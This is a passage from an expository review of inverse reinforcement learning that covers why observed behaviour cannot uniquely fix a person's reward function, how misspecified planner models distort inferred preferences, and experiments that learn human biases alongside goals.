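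Researchers normally judge a model of behaviour by its accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model only lets a machine imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine needs an account of which parts of the behaviour are errors. Christiano calls this account "the main affair". Simple accounts, such as treating errors as random noise, have been good enough for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

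### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the problem into a theorem. They describe an agent as a planner p and a reward function R. The pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if the planner turns R into π:

p(R) = π

The observer knows the agent's policy π exactly, and everything about the environment, so watching the agent for longer would add no information. For simplicity, the policy gives a single action in each situation.

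Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner returns π for every input.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. Its importance lies in what it implies for Bayes' rule. To work out how likely a policy is under a given reward function, an observer has to average over planners:

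P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

Inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour requires a prior P(p) over planners. Inverse planning supplies this prior by assigning probability 1 to a single planner, usually the Boltzmann planner.

### Watching the agent in more situations

An observer that knows the planner also faces some ambiguity, but of a milder kind. Doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged, for example. So does a change known as *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ to each situation and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

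R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's discount factor, the weight it gives to a reward one step later. The agent gains a bonus on arriving somewhere and loses it on leaving, so the total reward changes by the same amount for every plan. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that this ambiguity remains for a standard noisy planner, even if the observer knows γ and how the environment works.

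*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward function up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the observer knows what kind of planner the agent has.

If the planner is unknown, observing the agent in a new environment may not help, because a planner that ignores its input can produce whatever the agent does there too. Suppose someone picks a snack when it is close at hand but orders a meal when choosing in the morning. The morning order suggests that they prefer the meal, but it also fits someone who truly wants the snack in the evening and enjoys ordering something sensible in the morning.

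*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows why more data of the same kind cannot settle such a case. If two possible worlds produce the same data, any procedure gives each answer with the same probability in both. When the right answers differ, the procedure's probabilities of giving them add up to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

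The cost of this ignorance can be high. For a helper that follows policy π while the true reward function is R, the *regret* is the value that the helper fails to obtain:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Regret is the difference between V*, the value of the best possible policy, and the value of the policy the helper chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for every policy, some reward function gives at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose that a helper must serve either the snack or the meal, and that one of them is worth 1 to the person and the other −1. Serving the wrong one gives a regret of 2, the worst possible. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 either way, and no other strategy can guarantee less.

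### Four explanations of one habit

The simplest case is a person who always takes the snack. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any behaviour without explaining it. The table shows these pairs for this case, along with the explanation most people would find more sensible.

| Planner | Reward function | What the person is like | Advice to a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
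| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the snack, 0 for the meal | Always does what they want | Keep plenty of snacks in the house |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the snack, 0 for the meal | Always does what they least want | Serve the meal and never let them choose |
| Indifferent: takes the snack whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing | Do anything, since nothing matters to them |
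| Present-biased: overrates whatever is close at hand | 1 for the meal, 0 for the snack | Prefers the meal but gives in | Let them order the meal in the morning |

All four pairs predict that the person will take the snack, so observing this cannot change their relative probabilities. Observing what the person orders in the morning would test the present-biased pair, which predicts the meal, but the degenerate pairs can fit either result. The greedy pair, for instance, gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, so if the person orders the meal in the morning, that order gets a reward of 1.

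### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. An observer can turn this into a prior by halving a pair's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program. A pair that needs 20 more bits than another then starts out about a million times less likely. If both pairs fit the whole policy, no observation will change that ratio.

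The degenerate pairs do well on this measure. Any program that produces a compatible pair (p, R) can also produce the policy, with one more instruction to apply p to R. A program that produces the policy can in turn produce the indifferent pair, with a short addition that wraps the policy in a planner and sets the reward to zero. Therefore

K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant that covers the additions. No compatible pair can be more than slightly simpler than the indifferent one, and similar reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

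The degenerate pairs can compress the data in the same way as a sensible explanation. A few tastes and biases could account for thousands of choices that would otherwise need a long list. The shortest program for the policy may well contain those tastes and biases, but the indifferent pair can put that entire program inside its planner. Favouring simplicity therefore selects a compact description of the behaviour without identifying any part of it as what the person wants.

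Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible pair from one with the opposite reward function. Negating the reward function, and having the planner negate it again before planning, leaves the behaviour the same and adds only a few instructions. Doing this to the present-biased pair gives a person who prefers the snack but plans as if they preferred the meal.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue, but do not prove, that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to include the strength of each bias in each situation. In one experiment they cite, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, between people and even within one person over time, so a pair that matches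 anyone's judgements must contain information about whose judgements they are. Even if this conjecture is false, simplicity cannot rule out the mirror image.

The argument depends on the language in which the programs are written. In a language designed to encode the sensible pair as a single "0", that pair would be the simplest. Switching languages changes every program's length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations used above, such as applying a planner or negating a reward, take only short programs. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. A language with short words for temptation and regret might favour the present-biased pair, but its designer would have built in an assumption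 about how people make decisions.

Other measures of simplicity do not seem to help either. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent pair is still close to the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but allows new degenerate pairs that split the policy between them.

### Normative assumptions

People infer one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they cannot learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. One example is that what people order in advance reflects what they want better than what they grab on the spot. Under this assumption, the morning order is evidence that the person wants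 the meal. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for such assumptions to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

Asking the person does not avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. A planner that ignores its input can still produce the words "I wish I ate fewer snacks". *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* says that direct statements of preference can help distinguish two worlds, but only if the statements are reliable. Treating them as reliable is often sound, but it is a normative assumption.

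Some assumptions are weaker than constant rationality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning a task. In one version of the problem, the researchers assume only that the person's policy approaches a Boltzmann policy over time. They prove that some methods can then recover preferences, and that in other cases no method can guarantee this. The assumption suits a chess beginner better than the person with the snacks, whose bias may never fade.

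An observer can also change the situation instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers users whose biases distort what they learn from evidence. Actions alone may never reveal which users have a fixed distortion. Confirmation bias, where a user's current beliefs affect how they take in new evidence, becomes identifiable when the observer adds a block of trials with no reward. This result depends on a mathematical model of the bias, so it too starts with an assumption about the planner.

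### What a black-box model can still do

None of this limits prediction, because the theorem assumes the observer already knows the whole policy, and all compatible pairs lead to the same predictions.

The theorem applies whenever someone interprets the model's internal state as a preference. ToMnet's character embeddings separated agents by favourite object, which suggests that the network had learned what each agent wanted. That interpretation relies on the agents having planned optimally, which Rabinowitz and colleagues knew because they had written the planner. A second population could have every reward negated and a planner that seeks the lowest total reward. Its agents would move in exactly the same way, so ToMnet would receive the same data and could form the same embeddings, but the group labelled "prefers blue" would consist of agents that most wanted to avoid blue.

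An embedding trained on people's choices has the same limitation. Adding an output for preferences requires labelled examples, and whoever labels them must first decide which choices are mistakes.

Looking inside the agent could help more than looking inside the observer's network. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and must decide whether to match Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Either way, she makes the same bet. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she bets when she expects to win or when she expects to lose, provided the variable names mean what they appear to mean. A network trained to predict Alice's bets need not copy this part of her code, because either version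 gives the right prediction.

### How wrong the assumed planner can be

In practice, researchers assume a planner and hope that it is close enough to the person's real one. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared observers that knew which bias a simulated agent had with observers that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inferences much more than the biases themselves did. For example, an agent that looked only a few steps ahead went to a nearby reward because it could not see a better one further away. The Boltzmann observer inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one.

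*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which errors the standard planners tolerate, given unlimited data. An observer that assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee if the agent deviates from it at all. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality can have the wrong β and still rank all policies correctly. If it only has to identify the best policy, it tolerates any planner that takes every action with some probability and the best action most often. In the snack example, the observer can therefore identify the best policy for a person who is merely noisier than it assumes, but it has no such guarantee for a person who gives in to the nearby snack.

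No standard planner is robust to a wrong discount factor, and potential shaping shows why. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.98 and the potential Φ is 1,000 at the bakery and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds a reward of 980 for arriving at the bakery and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving one step later. At the moment of arrival, the later penalty is worth 980, so the two cancel and the person behaves as if neither existed. An observer that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 values the penalty at 990, so each visit appears to lose 10. The observer cannot tell from behaviour whether the person's reward function includes this shaping, but under the observer's discount factor, the reward functions with and without it can lead to different plans. If Φ is large enough, even a tiny error in the discount factor can have this effect.

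Skalse and Abate confirmed this in a 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, which measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be within less than 0.5 of the true one. The same is true of errors about how the environment works. People may not even have a single discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, cites extensive research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to what is immediately available.

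These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, including ones with very large values of Φ. Some of the problems disappear if the observer correctly assumes that the reward has a simpler form. For instance, when only one transition gives any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

The follow-up also shows that a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences. With β = 1, someone who prefers the meal by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers the snack by the same amount chooses the meal 49.75% of the time. Misjudging the policy by half a percentage point is therefore enough to mistake one person for the other. The 2024 distance counts this mistake as a complete reversal because it ignores the overall size of the rewards, even though either person would lose very little by being served the wrong dish.

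Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they first show that a small error in the assumed planner can make the inferred reward badly wrong. When actions can vary continuously, this can happen with any dataset. The true planner need only differ from the assumed one in a tiny range around each observed action, making that action much more likely under one particular reward function. They consider such a precisely placed bias unlikely in a real person.

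Their positive result applies if the data single out one reward function and both planners are *strongly log-concave*. Roughly, this means that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes attractive again. If θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̂ for the inferred ones, then on average

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/k) × D

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assumed planner's action probabilities are from the person's, and k measures how sharply the planners' probabilities change with the parameters. With k = 0.5 and D = 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. The bound is on the squared error, so halving the allowed error requires cutting D to a quarter.

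The snack example meets these conditions if the strength of the preference has known limits. If the meal is better by 1 and the pull of the nearby snack is 0.2, the observer infers that the meal is better by 0.8, so a small bias causes a small error. In the original example, the pull is larger and puts the snack ahead. The bound still holds, because D is large too, but it no longer guarantees anything useful. An ordinary planner can also fail the conditions. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

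Skalse and Abate object that most real data do not single out one reward function, and that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds. They also criticise the measure of error, because two very small reward functions can be close in ordinary distance and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and that a better measure is needed. They say they set aside the problem of identifying a unique reward to study misspecification on its own.

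Their experiments support the optimistic view for the biases they tried. In grid worlds where simulated agents were short-sighted or overestimated their control over their movements, the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the assumed policy was close to the real one. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's location from these games. Its estimates steadily improved as the researchers changed its assumed planner from a near-optimal one to one that imitated the players.

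The researchers could measure this improvement because they knew where the pad was and assumed that the players wanted to land on it. That assumption is safe in a landing game, where a crash is obviously a mistake. But when a person reaches for a snack, the observer is still trying to find out whether that is a mistake.

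## Learning the bias and the goal together

Any reward function can fit observed behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, so an observer has to assume something about the planner, but not everything. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues had a neural network learn most of the planner. They trained the network to plan like the *demonstrator*, the agent being observed, including its biases. They then searched for the reward function that would make the network behave like the demonstrator. If the network had learned to overrate whatever is close at hand, the observer could explain why someone takes a nearby snack without concluding that they prefer it.

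Choosing in advance which bias to model is risky because the choice may be wrong. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer that accounts only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and a helper might then delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

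### A neural network that plans

Shah and colleagues needed a planner that gradient descent could adjust. They started from value iteration, the algorithm behind ToMnet's goal-directed agents. For each square s and action a, it computes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to square s′, and V(s′) is the highest Q value at that square. The algorithm then repeats the calculation with the new values. Suppose the bakery has a value of 1, moves carry no penalty and always succeed, and γ is 0.9. After one round, the square next to the bakery has a value of 0.9, and after two rounds, the next square away from the bakery has a value of 0.81. With enough rounds, the values increase with each step towards the bakery.

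A *value iteration network*, which Tamar and colleagues published in 2016, carries out these steps in the layers of a neural network. On a grid, an action leads only to nearby squares, so a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights around every square, can compute the sum. Another standard operation picks the highest value. Training sets the weights, so the designer does not specify the probabilities. The planner becomes overconfident if the weights exaggerate the probability of the most likely outcome, and short-sighted if they shrink distant values too quickly.

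Shah and colleagues used ten rounds of this calculation. They also added a layer to process the reward, because this helped the network learn optimal planning better. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he thought the network's horizon was still too short for it to represent optimal planning exactly.

### Fitting the planner and fitting the rewards

The network f, with weights θ, takes a maze and a reward function and outputs a policy. A loss L measures how far this policy is from the demonstrator's, on the same logarithmic scale as ToMnet's action loss. With W for a list of mazes, R for the reward functions in them and Π for the demonstrator's policies, there are two operations:

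Fit the planner: choose θ to minimise L(f_θ(W, R), Π), with R fixed

Fit the rewards: choose R to minimise L(f_θ(W, R), Π), with θ fixed

Gradient descent fits both the planner and the rewards. Fitting the planner is ordinary training, which adjusts the network's weights. When fitting the rewards, gradient descent keeps the weights fixed and changes the numbers on the reward map. If the walker steps east and the network gives that step a probability of only 20%, gradient descent might raise the rewards to the east until the step becomes likely.

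Shah and colleagues combined these operations into two algorithms. Both assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar mazes, so they use a single network for all of them and keep it simple with a small penalty on large weights. Shah told Filan that he couldn't state this assumption formally. A planner that follows unrelated rules in different mazes is technically still one planner, so the assumption depends on a preference for simple planners. That preference can't distinguish a reward function from its negative, so each algorithm needs a second assumption.

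The *known-rewards algorithm* assumes the observer knows what the demonstrator wanted in some of the mazes. It fits the planner on those, freezes it, and then fits the rewards in the remaining mazes.

The *near-optimal algorithm* does not need known rewards, but it assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first generates random mazes and rewards, computes the optimal policies, and fits the planner to them. It then uses this planner to make a first estimate of what the demonstrator wants. Finally, it adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they match the demonstrator's behaviour.

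The near-optimal algorithm applies its assumption of near-optimality only by starting from an optimal planner. Nothing in the loss stops the planner from drifting away from optimality during training, so the strength of the assumption depends on details such as how long training lasts. Filan suggested penalising the planner for moving away from the optimal weights. Shah agreed that this would be easier to control, and said that starting from an optimal planner was just the first approach he thought of.

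People's rewards are hard to know. Filan mentioned a method from economics, which is to pay participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so under expected utility theory they are worth exactly twice as much as one. But people who distort probabilities may value them differently, so even this method depends on an assumption about the planner.

### Twelve simulated demonstrators

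The tests used random mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. A move could fail and send the agent sideways. Shah and colleagues programmed six kinds of demonstrator:

- The optimal demonstrator makes no mistakes.
- The myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead and heads for nearby rewards.
- The naive demonstrator discounts hyperbolically and doesn't foresee temptation, so it may set out for a large reward and stop at a small one on the way.
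- The sophisticated demonstrator has the same weakness but plans around it, taking a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the small reward.
- The overconfident demonstrator underestimates the risk of slipping and takes short paths past penalties.
- The underconfident demonstrator overestimates that risk and makes long detours.

Each of the six demonstrators also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all. Every method received 8,000 policies. The known-rewards algorithm was given the rewards for 7,000 of them, used these to fit the planner, and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The observer saw what the demonstrator would do on every square of a maze, which is far more information than a single walk would give.

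The researchers scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally for it and measuring the true reward the resulting policy earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They compared the two algorithms with neural planners trained to imitate either an optimal agent or a Boltzmann-rational one. They also tried an exact planner, a version of value iteration smoothed slightly to allow gradient descent. The table shows average results for the six demonstrators without noise, the six with noise, and all twelve.

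| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Known-rewards algorithm | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Near-optimal algorithm | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions on average. Much of this advantage comes from not having to know whether the demonstrator is noisy. An observer that knew this and always picked the better of the two fixed assumptions would average 85.7%, close to the near-optimal algorithm's score. For the six demonstrators without noise, the known-rewards algorithm did no better than assuming optimality, even though five of them were biased.

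Learning a bias helps most clearly with the noisy naive and sophisticated demonstrators, for which the known-rewards algorithm obtained 98.5% and 98.8% of the maximum reward, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% under the Boltzmann assumption. Without these two demonstrators, the near-optimal algorithm would be slightly ahead of the known-rewards algorithm, at 88.4% to 87.7%. Shah and colleagues suggest that starting from an optimal planner helps because most of the demonstrators are close to optimal.

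The scoring may also understate the harm done by a wrong assumption. An agent can do well in these mazes by going to the best square and staying there, so the observer mainly has to find that square. Shah and colleagues think this is why assuming optimality worked so well for demonstrators that were biased but not noisy, since those demonstrators usually reached the best square eventually. A task that required the observer to weigh several rewards against one another would be a harder test.

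### Did the neural planner cost more than it gained?

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural one. They cite the results for the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner obtained 98.1% of the maximum and the known-rewards algorithm obtained 86.9%. But the optimal demonstrator has no bias to learn, so this comparison can show only the loss.

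The results for the twelve demonstrators depend on whether they were noisy. Without noise, the exact planner obtained about 9 points more than a neural planner that also assumed optimality, and learning the bias recovered none of that difference. The paper's conclusion holds for these demonstrators. With noise, the exact planner obtained only 48.1%, and less than 9% for two of the demonstrators. One likely reason is that an observer that doesn't allow for random mistakes has to attribute them to rewards that don't exist. The known-rewards algorithm beat the exact planner by 44 points on the noisy demonstrators and by almost 18 points overall.

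An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten everything else in the table, but the paper does not report one, so its results cannot show that exact planning is better in general. They do show that an inaccurate planner can be more useful than an exact one when its tendencies better match the behaviour being modelled.

The figures for the near-optimal algorithm, which the paper calls Algorithm 2, are also inconsistent. The text gives its score for the optimal demonstrator as 86.2%. In the full table of results, 86.2% belongs to a variant that alternates between fitting the planner and fitting the rewards, while the algorithm as described, which fits them together, has 88.5%. The text also says that fitting them together works better, which agrees with the table's labels, so the figure in the text most likely comes from the wrong column. The difference is too small to affect the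 conclusions.

### Good predictions from a meaningless reward

The most important result for learned models of minds comes from a version of the near-optimal algorithm that Shah and colleagues deliberately weakened. They left out the optimal starting point and fitted the planner and the rewards together from scratch. They then measured how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions in new mazes, which had the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

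| Method | Actions predicted | Reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Near-optimal algorithm | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Known-rewards algorithm | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

Fitting from scratch gave the best predictions but recovered almost none of the reward, while the method with the worst predictions recovered nearly all of it. Fitting from scratch also predicted best for each of the other eleven demonstrators. Researchers usually select models of human choice by how well they predict, and doing that here would lead them to the method whose rewards are useless.

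The planner could not have made good predictions by memorising routes, because the walls had moved. Nor could it have stored each maze's destinations in its weights, since one small network was used for thousands of mazes. The reward maps must therefore have contained information about where the demonstrator was going. But nothing in training required the planner to move towards high numbers. It could have learned to move towards low numbers, or towards some pattern across neighbouring squares, and training would have adjusted the maps to match. Such a map works only with the planner it was trained with. An optimal planner goes to the wrong places because it treats high numbers as high rewards.

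Shah told Filan that the rewards learned this way are essentially arbitrary. The true rewards in these mazes were roughly symmetric between good and bad, so optimising an arbitrary reward function should earn about zero on average. The score was the same for all twelve demonstrators, 2.6% with a margin of 3.7 points, which suggests that the optimal planner behaved much the same whatever the demonstrator wanted.

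Starting with a planner trained to plan optimally prevents this because it already treats high numbers as desirable, so the first reward maps fitted to it use the same convention. Later training can then adjust the planner towards the demonstrator's biases without it having to learn a new encoding of reward. This lowers predictive accuracy for the optimal demonstrator by about 9 points.

The exact planner's low accuracy of 25.7% is harder to explain, since choosing among the five actions at random would give 20%. The paper notes that a square often has several equally good actions, which makes the demonstrator's choice hard to predict, but that applies to every method. The exact planner may have identified the right destinations but assigned the wrong probabilities to the steps leading there.

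### What irrational behaviour can reveal

Bias makes inference harder for an observer that has the wrong planner. With the right planner, it can make inference easier, as Chan, Critch and Dragan showed in *Human irrationality*. They described each bias as a change to the *Bellman update*, the calculation that value iteration repeats:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

| Part of the update | Replacement | Bias |
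|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | An average that favours better actions | Boltzmann noise |
| Probability P | Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 | Illusion of control, for n above 1 |
| Probability P | P × exp(ω × value of the outcome), rescaled | Optimism, or pessimism if ω is negative |
| Reward r | log(1 + r) for gains, −c log(1 + \|r\|) for losses | Aversion to losses, for large c |
| The sum of present and future reward | Something closer to the larger of the two | Caring only about the best moment |
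| Discount factor γ | A lower value, or a cut-off after h steps | Short-sightedness |

For example, suppose a step works 80% of the time and otherwise sends the agent to the left. With n = 2, the probabilities become 0.64 and 0.04 before rescaling, so the agent plans as if the step worked 94% of the time.

The researchers generated 20 small random environments and 64 possible reward functions for each. An observer that knew the agent's exact bias watched up to 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule. For every kind of bias except the distorted rewards, the researchers found at least one strength at which the observer learned more than it could from a perfectly rational agent. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the behaviour less informative.

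Rational behaviour can hide how strong a preference is, because a rational agent always takes the best option, however small its advantage. Suppose a person prefers the meal to the snack by 1, 2 or 3 units. A rational person always takes the meal, so the observer cannot tell which number is right. A person with Boltzmann noise and β = 1 takes the meal 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so with enough choices the observer can work out the number. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems, rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while a Boltzmann policy identifies it completely. The proof assumes that the observer knows both β and the exact policy. In practice, the observer has to estimate the policy from choices, and it takes many choices to tell 95% from 98%.

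Systematic biases can have the same effect. In one of the paper's grids, a rational agent always detours to a large reward, whether a smaller one nearby is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted agent goes to the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, so its route reveals that value.

The researchers also simulated a driver merging between two cars, with four equally likely preferences for speed. An observer with no evidence would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Watching a driver that planned seven steps ahead reduced the loss only to 1.383, because all four preferences led to much the same merge. The loss fell to 0.690 with a driver that planned three steps ahead, because its bad driving revealed more about its preference. When it cared enough about speed, it went off the road to overtake.

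These gains depend on knowing the bias. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality instead, its conclusions could be worse than if it had not watched at all. In the driving example, an observer that ends up giving the true preference 10% probability has a log loss of 2.3, up from 1.386 at the start. But even assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and so was confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed cut-off.

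This tolerance is encouraging for learned planners, which will never match a person exactly. In a footnote, Chan and colleagues call the benefit Shah and colleagues obtained "very limited", and note that Shah and colleagues attributed this to the brittleness of their neural planner. That description is a little harsh, since the known-rewards algorithm averaged almost 10 points more than the Boltzmann assumption. In their own experiments, Chan and colleagues gave the observer the true planner or a hand-written approximation to it, so they measured how much a good model of bias helps but didn't show how to learn one.

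Chan and colleagues simulated all of these agents too, partly because a test with people would require knowing what the participants want.

### Later attempts

Some later work has focused on the planner. Training a value iteration network means sending corrections back through every round of the calculation, so longer plans require more computation. Northeastern University's *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* uses the fact that the values satisfy the Bellman equation once they stop changing. It computes the corrections directly from that equation, so the computation they require no longer grows with the length of the plan. This could remove the limit of ten rounds, though the abstract describes progress on large planning tasks and does not mention biased demonstrators.

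In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reran the maze tests without a planner, using a network that takes the demonstrator's policy as input and outputs the reward map directly. They trained it on 5,000 policies with known rewards. The network came close to the maximum reward with all twelve demonstrators, and matched or beat the known-rewards algorithm on each.

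This changes the interpretation of the 2019 results. The neural planner's inaccuracy came from one method, which first imitated the demonstrator and then worked backwards through the imitation to infer the goal. A network can learn to infer the goal directly from the same kind of data. However, this approach gives the observer no model of how the demonstrator plans, so the observer cannot predict what the same demonstrator would do with a different goal. The approach also still needs known rewards, unlike the near-optimal algorithm.

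Schwarzer and colleagues also tested simulated robot arms, including some that made systematic errors. One kind of demonstrator reached for the point

target = centre + α(goal − centre)

At α = 1 the arm reaches for the goal, and at α = −1 it reaches for the goal's mirror image on the other side of the centre. A network trained on enough examples can undo the reflection, so the mirrored movement is as informative as the correct one. At α = 0 the arm always reaches for the centre, so no observer could infer the goal. Accordingly, the network did much better with errors that it could reverse than with heavy random noise. It could even learn from gestures, in which the arm reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. Robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 at bringing the object there, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true rewards.

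When the training examples left out some of the situations a robot could get into, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks, which the robot pursued. An estimate can be accurate across the training examples but wrong in the situations an optimiser reaches. The method also requires the demonstrators to be of the same kind in training and in use. The researchers simulated the tasks, so they knew every true reward.

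Shah and colleagues assumed a single fixed planner, which they called a very strong assumption because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Two papers from 2026 relax this assumption. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* concerns the human ratings that developers use to train language models, and lets a rater's assumed rationality vary with the response they are judging. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, uses recorded human behaviour and lets the number of steps a person plans ahead depend on the situation.

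Their data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. The method trains several policies on one shared reward, each counting the reward over a different number of steps. A further network then mixes them:

π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) πₕ(a | s)

where πₕ is the policy that looks h steps ahead and p(h | s) is its weight in situation s. The reward comes from an adversarial method, in which one network learns to distinguish people's actions from the policies' and its output serves as the reward. The table shows how often each method's most probable action was the one the person took, in episodes left out of training.

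| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial method | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| With varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for varying foresight improved the predictions by about 10 points, but a network that simply imitated people still predicted better. The learned reward did not just mirror people's behaviour. In the road-crossing task, for example, it was higher for stepping forward than for standing still in all ten kinds of situation that Kim and colleagues examined, although people stood still more often than they stepped forward in six of them. This fits the idea that people want to cross and wait because of the traffic.

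But the new planner hardly changed the learned reward. The rewards learned with and without varying foresight correlated at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, nearly as closely as the rewards from two training runs of the same method. The standard method may already have found roughly the right reward, or both methods may be wrong in the same way. Better predictions can't show which is true, and there is no record of what the participants wanted.

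Kim and colleagues compared the inferred foresight with questionnaires and found partial evidence that it is real. People whose foresight varied less between situations tended to be more anxious, with a correlation of −0.30, but this weakened to −0.23 and lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for task performance. More impulsive people looked less far ahead near a vehicle in the crossing task and further ahead on the highway. The researchers reconcile these results by suggesting that impulsive people make the same adjustment as everyone else, only more strongly. But on the highway, the measure of this adjustment varied considerably between training runs. Kim and colleagues propose testing the inferred foresight more directly by putting the same person under time pressure and seeing whether it becomes shorter.

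## How learned models and inverse planning compare on the same tests

Researchers have mostly tested learned observers and inverse planners on different tasks, which makes their scores hard to compare. In 2021, two teams built benchmarks that suit both kinds of observer, using a format from experiments with infants, who look longer at events they don't expect. In one study, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. The experimenter then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, for the bear, which suggests they had expected the goal to be the ball rather than the location.

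To test a program, researchers replace looking time with a surprise score, which usually measures how far the agent's movements depart from the program's prediction. In each test, the program scores two videos and is right if it gives the higher score to the one labelled surprising, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

### Agents among walls and ramps

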